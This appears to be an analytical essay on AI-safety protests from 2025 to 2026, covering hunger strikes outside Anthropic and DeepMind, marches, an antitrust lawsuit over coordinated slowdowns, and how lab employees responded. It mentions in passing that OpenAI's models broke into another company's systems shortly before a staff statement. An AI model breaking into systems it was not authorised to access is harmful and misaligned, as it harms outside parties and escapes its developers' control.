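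Pressure from staff is another rival explanation, since executives can't build the models without them and so have to listen to them. When the two labs announced their training pauses, some people in the industry credited the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Roon, a well-known commentator who had signed it as an OpenAI employee, asked on X whether this was a "success story" for the statement. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The same week an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

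The protests may still have influenced the staff, who walked past them, and some may have signed more readily as a result, but nobody has measured any such indirect effect. On present evidence, the protests probably helped make the conditional pause a familiar idea, while the models' behaviour did far more to make executives talk about it.

### What one leader can deliver

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis, the one person who could have made the promise Trazzi wanted, gave up the daily running of DeepMind. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and of DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, including the development of its Gemini models, and reports to Pichai.

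Hassabis said he wanted time to influence how AGI turns out, and he may well be more useful to the protesters as an advocate. But "I think so" was his personal opinion and does not bind his successor. In the same announcement, Pichai told staff that they had to "accelerate all this work" and "continue to move fast". A written commitment from the company would still have applied after Hassabis changed jobs.

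The second limit is antitrust law. On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

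The suit's claims are unproven, but they concern the main weakness in Trazzi's demand. Competition law exists partly to stop rival companies agreeing to hold back their products, and good motives may not be a defence. Anthropic seems to have recognised this problem before the subscribers sued, because around the start of September it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. A company lawyer would much prefer "we expect" to "we commit", and would prefer a government order to either.

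### New targets

If lab leaders say that only governments can slow the race, protesters have a reason to take their demands to government. On 15 September, Trazzi wrote that Amodei and Altman had spent the past week advocating government intervention and that the federal government had not responded. He called a march for Thursday 17 September from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to San Francisco's City Hall. The marchers were to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause on frontier development in the city. In 2022, Reichstadter had also directed his climate fast at a mayor.

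The demand had always depended on every lab in the world, so a city was an odd place to send it. A citywide pause would directly affect Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would not meet Trazzi's original condition. The national government also seemed unlikely to support a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause".

Other protesters kept targeting the companies. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. Police arrested at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026).

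Four days later Elliot Callender began his hunger strike at the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that he listed eight conditions and said meeting any one of them would end the strike. Anthropic could meet one by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or another by halting all its AI work and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet one by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development, or another by using executive powers in California or Washington to halt recursive self-improvement domestically.

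The other four conditions required nothing from anyone in power. He would stop if he found a better use for his time, if someone produced a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapsed for more than 72 hours, or if his health fell below limits he had set. As reported, none of the eight conditions requires a personal answer from Amodei.

Of all the hunger strikers' requests, the warning label is the easiest for a lab to grant, and TechSpot pointed out that Anthropic had already told investors something similar in its share prospectus. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) also quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more. This sounds more like coercion than anything Trazzi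 tried, but the limits Callender set to protect his health remove much of the threat.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and several others sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). Callender was still outside on 2 December.

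## Does personal pressure alienate sympathetic people inside the labs?

Personal pressure might alienate sympathetic people inside the labs, but there is little evidence that it has. Those who raise this worry publicly are mostly fellow campaigners and forum commenters. In published accounts of the hunger strikes, no lab employee says the protests turned them against the cause.

### The argument and who makes it

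Some lab employees and executives share the protesters' fear of catastrophe and can change a lab from within, for instance by arguing for more safety research. If protesters cast the lab's leader as a villain, these insiders may feel they have to defend him, or may come to distrust the movement. The worry is that the protesters would then lose more influence inside the lab than they gain outside it.

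Some people inside the labs are sympathetic, including Amodei and Hassabis, and these insiders have some influence. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, safety researchers have persuaded labs to devote significant computing power to alignment, the work of making AI systems' goals match people's.

Trazzi was counting on that influence too. In a comment under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he recalled the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. He believed the pressure on Anthropic then came mainly from its investor Amazon and its own safety-conscious staff, so he expected a fast at the entrance to stir debate among the staff, especially if security threw the striker out. Trazzi and the critics agree that insiders matter but disagree about how a protest affects them.

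The plainest statement of this worry well predates the hunger strikes. After a March 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, people debated online whether to blockade OpenAI's offices. One commenter listed what could go wrong, including "OpenAI engineers becoming hostile to safety efforts", but cited no engineer who felt that way.

The same commenter wanted would-be protesters to consult widely first because of the *unilateralist's curse*. When many people separately consider a harmful action, it will happen if even one of them misjudges it and goes ahead. If ten people each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the action is a good idea, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 65%. Reichstadter and Trazzi each talked to a sceptic before they began their hunger strikes, and both went ahead.

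The writer Anton Leicht raised a related concern when arguing against building a mass movement, though his argument was not about hunger strikes in particular. Transformer reported that he feared courting the public would lead people to associate sensible safety groups with protesters who look like cranks. If he is right, safety researchers who have never protested could find it harder to get their bosses to listen to them.

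Some potential sympathisers outside the labs were put off. Under another copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter thought Reichstadter's fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post to the moderators so that nobody would copy him. Michael Dickens replied that effective altruists dismiss hunger strikes too quickly. Seven readers marked their agreement with him and none marked disagreement. That is a small sample, but it suggests that the angriest comment wasn't typical.

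### Does a hunger strike make its target a villain?

Samin came closest to the alienation argument when he discussed the strikes. He described the strikers as feeling that "some awful people are going to kill everyone". Trazzi objected that he had never framed Hassabis as a villain or called anyone awful, and asked for a source. He pointed out that he had asked Hassabis only for the conditional promise.

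Samin replied that Trazzi had chosen the wrong tactic, because a hunger strike makes the target look like a villain if he refuses, whatever the striker says about him. Another commenter asked whether any protest could avoid this, since it is hard to accuse someone of risking human extinction without implying that he is doing something terrible. Samin thought other protests could at least focus on a bad decision and ask the target to reverse it, whereas a hunger strike shows the target choosing to let a person suffer.

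Samin is right that the tactic is itself an accusation. It makes a chief executive look callous if he ignores a starving man for three weeks, whereas he could ignore a petition and just look busy. Trazzi's polite wording could soften the accusation but not remove it. Most of his announcement also came from a statement in which Reichstadter told Anthropic's staff to stop "their reckless actions". And Trazzi told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is by coming every day and "actually being annoying", which would probably annoy the people who work there too.

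Still, Samin objected that the strike would villainise executives to no purpose, not that it would make their employees rally round them or lose the movement its sympathisers at DeepMind. When the other commenter argued that some AI executives might deserve to look evil, because they put status and profit ahead of checking whether their companies will kill everyone, Samin said he had no problem with painting people as evil. But he didn't see how a hunger strike would persuade the public that they are, or what good it would do.

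### The case for censure

Other campaigners think lab leaders and their staff deserve the blame, and the movement has little to lose by offending them. Holly Elmore, who runs Pause AI's American branch, wrote in a farewell post to effective altruists that influence from within "doesn't work". She said that anyone who expected to change an AI company's agenda or values from inside was deluded, and that people who stayed friendly with the labs should be ashamed. She would not be friends with lab employees, she wrote, but they could still contact her to pass on damaging information or get help leaving.

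One reader replied that they had given Pause AI $30,000, partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, and that it was a bad idea to write off people like them. This is the clearest documented case of a campaigner putting off a sympathiser. But the donor didn't claim to work at a lab, and Elmore was attacking a whole community rather than pressing one executive for an answer. Another reader thought Elmore might well be right, and suspected that fear of social awkwardness was the main reason more people didn't openly oppose taking jobs at the labs.

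Some evidence supports her view of insiders. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how a former employee sent Hassabis a proposal about military uses of AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who let it sit until Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon. According to the essay, the deal had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying", and the employee resigned. This dispute was about weapons and surveillance, not extinction, and the employee thinks the effort may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. But the proposal failed even though the employee had reached Hassabis, whom Trazzi was also trying to reach, without annoying anybody.

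A long online argument about Anthropic in 2025 shows why people disagree about censure. One participant said it wasn't their job to convince Anthropic's staff that they were doing wrong, because financial incentives made the staff the hardest people to convince. The participant argued that it is reasonable to try to stop someone who is endangering everyone you know, and that social disapproval is one way to do it. Someone who disagreed wanted Anthropic's critics to propose a specific alternative and work out where they and the company's defenders actually disagreed.

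One participant offered a possible defence of working at Anthropic. An employee who thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does might reasonably prefer Anthropic to win. But another participant pointed out that this comparison assumes Anthropic builds AGI first and its rivals then don't build it at all.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Assume that a rival will certainly build AGI if Anthropic doesn't, and that the two risks are independent:

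- If Anthropic stays out, the risk is 30%.
- If Anthropic builds AGI first and the rival never does, the risk is 15%.
- If Anthropic builds it first and the rival builds it anyway, the world has to survive both. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%, so the risk is about 40%.

On these numbers, Anthropic reduces the danger only if its success has more than a 41% chance of keeping the rival from building AGI. Anthropic could also help by making the rival safer through its research or example, which the person who offered the defence also had in mind.

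An employee who has never thought about all this might change course because a stranger calls them reckless, but one who has thought it through won't. Part of the same argument was that a few researchers have made many of the field's breakthroughs, so a handful of resignations could matter a great deal. If so, protesters would be mistaken to assume that employees can't be won over.

### How people at the labs have reacted

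The strikers themselves reported a friendly response from lab employees. During his fast, Trazzi said he had talked to two sympathetic DeepMind employees and to David Silver, one of the lab's best-known researchers, who was vaguely sympathetic. One commenter had expected less sympathy and thought better of the strike as a result. In 2026 Trazzi wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind".

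Samin doubted that this was worth much. He said some people at DeepMind already put the chance of doom higher than Eliezer Yudkowsky does, and Yudkowsky is probably the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Such people would sympathise with Trazzi, but Samin questioned whether they would do anything differently at work. He could imagine the strike prompting them to raise the subject with colleagues. This is an important concession, because internal debate was much of what Trazzi had hoped a hunger strike would start.

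In November 2026, Callender similarly claimed that several Anthropic employees had responded favourably to his appeals, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on another outlet's account. He said the same of people he believed had links to the investment firm a16z. That would be more surprising, because a16z has helped fund a political campaign for candidates who support the AI industry.

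All of these reports come from the protesters, and nobody seems to have asked the employees who walked past without stopping what they thought. The reports probably overstate the goodwill, because employees who like the protest may be more likely to stop and chat than those who find it offensive.

Employees' later actions are better evidence because they don't depend on a striker's memory. In July 2026, after ten months of fasts and marches, more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier". Some used language that resembled protest slogans. "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," said Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as The Next Web reported. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that his chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talking so much about doom. By October, International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are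 Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) was reporting that researchers wanted a bigger say on safety.

So the protests clearly didn't eliminate sympathy inside the labs. They may not have increased it either, since the statement came days after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. More people might also have signed if nobody had protested.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 raises the same problem. His post about it got more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the resignation with earlier ones over safety and suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public for it. He does not mention the hunger strikes or marches as a cause of the resignation or the post's reach.

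Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. They spoke out instead of defending their CEO, a year after a man went on hunger strike outside the company's building and accused the CEO of risking everyone's lives. Their response also partly supports Samin, because Hubinger could hold these views and still lead research at the company.

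The incident most likely to have frightened employees came in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a possible danger from Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder. According to Morgan, the group had expelled Kirchner after he hit its new leader during a dispute over money, and when he disappeared, a member warned the police that he might be a threat to people at AI labs. Members said they knew of no specific threat. Stop AI and Pause AI both condemned violence, and at a vigil that winter, Stop AI's members prayed for the safety of lab workers. Employees who went through the lockdown might reasonably be wary of even peaceful protesters at the entrance.

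### What experiments on protest can add

Experiments on extreme protest support both sides. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. They identified less with protesters whose actions they thought immoral. These effects appeared largely regardless of participants' earlier views, so sympathisers may not be more forgiving of extreme tactics.

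But these researchers counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Sitting in a folding chair without eating for two weeks is neither, so the results apply much better to the protesters who blocked Anthropic's front doors than to Reichstadter's fast.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found that a radical group made a moderate group in the same movement more popular, because the moderates looked more reasonable beside it. The paper reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical aims alone did not. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that Insulate Britain blocked major roads, annoyed the public and declared that it had failed,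 but that more moderate groups working on home insulation then gained ground.

A similar effect inside a lab would help sympathetic employees, whose requests for a bigger safety budget might sound modest compared with the chalkboard outside. But both sets of experiments tested members of the public, who had no salary, shares or friendships at stake. Employees might take offence much more readily, or much less readily because they already know the arguments.

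### Asking and accusing

Personal pressure ranges from a polite question to an accusation of crime, though critics who warn about alienation often treat it as one thing. The March 2026 marchers asked Amodei, Altman and Musk whether they would pause if everyone else did. In November 2025, an investigator climbed on stage at a public event to serve Altman with a subpoena for the trial of Stop AI members, and the group claimed responsibility on social media. A year later, protesters at a rally called for Anthropic's executives to go to jail.

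Some of this harshness may come from protesters' wider politics. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, told Morgan that corporations run the world and "don't care what happens to people", and that she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to the billionaires. Her position is coherent, but it hardly allows for an executive who does care. Reichstadter told Morgan he wasn't necessarily trying to reach everybody and was looking for enough people "willing to push back".

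Many people who fear AI still seem reluctant to go that far. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", and in December 2026 Pho described a gap between campaigners' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. If sympathetic insiders are similar, the form of the demand probably matters a lot. An engineer at Anthropic can repeat the marchers' question at a staff meeting and press Amodei for a better answer, but seems very unlikely to ask him when he will be going to prison.
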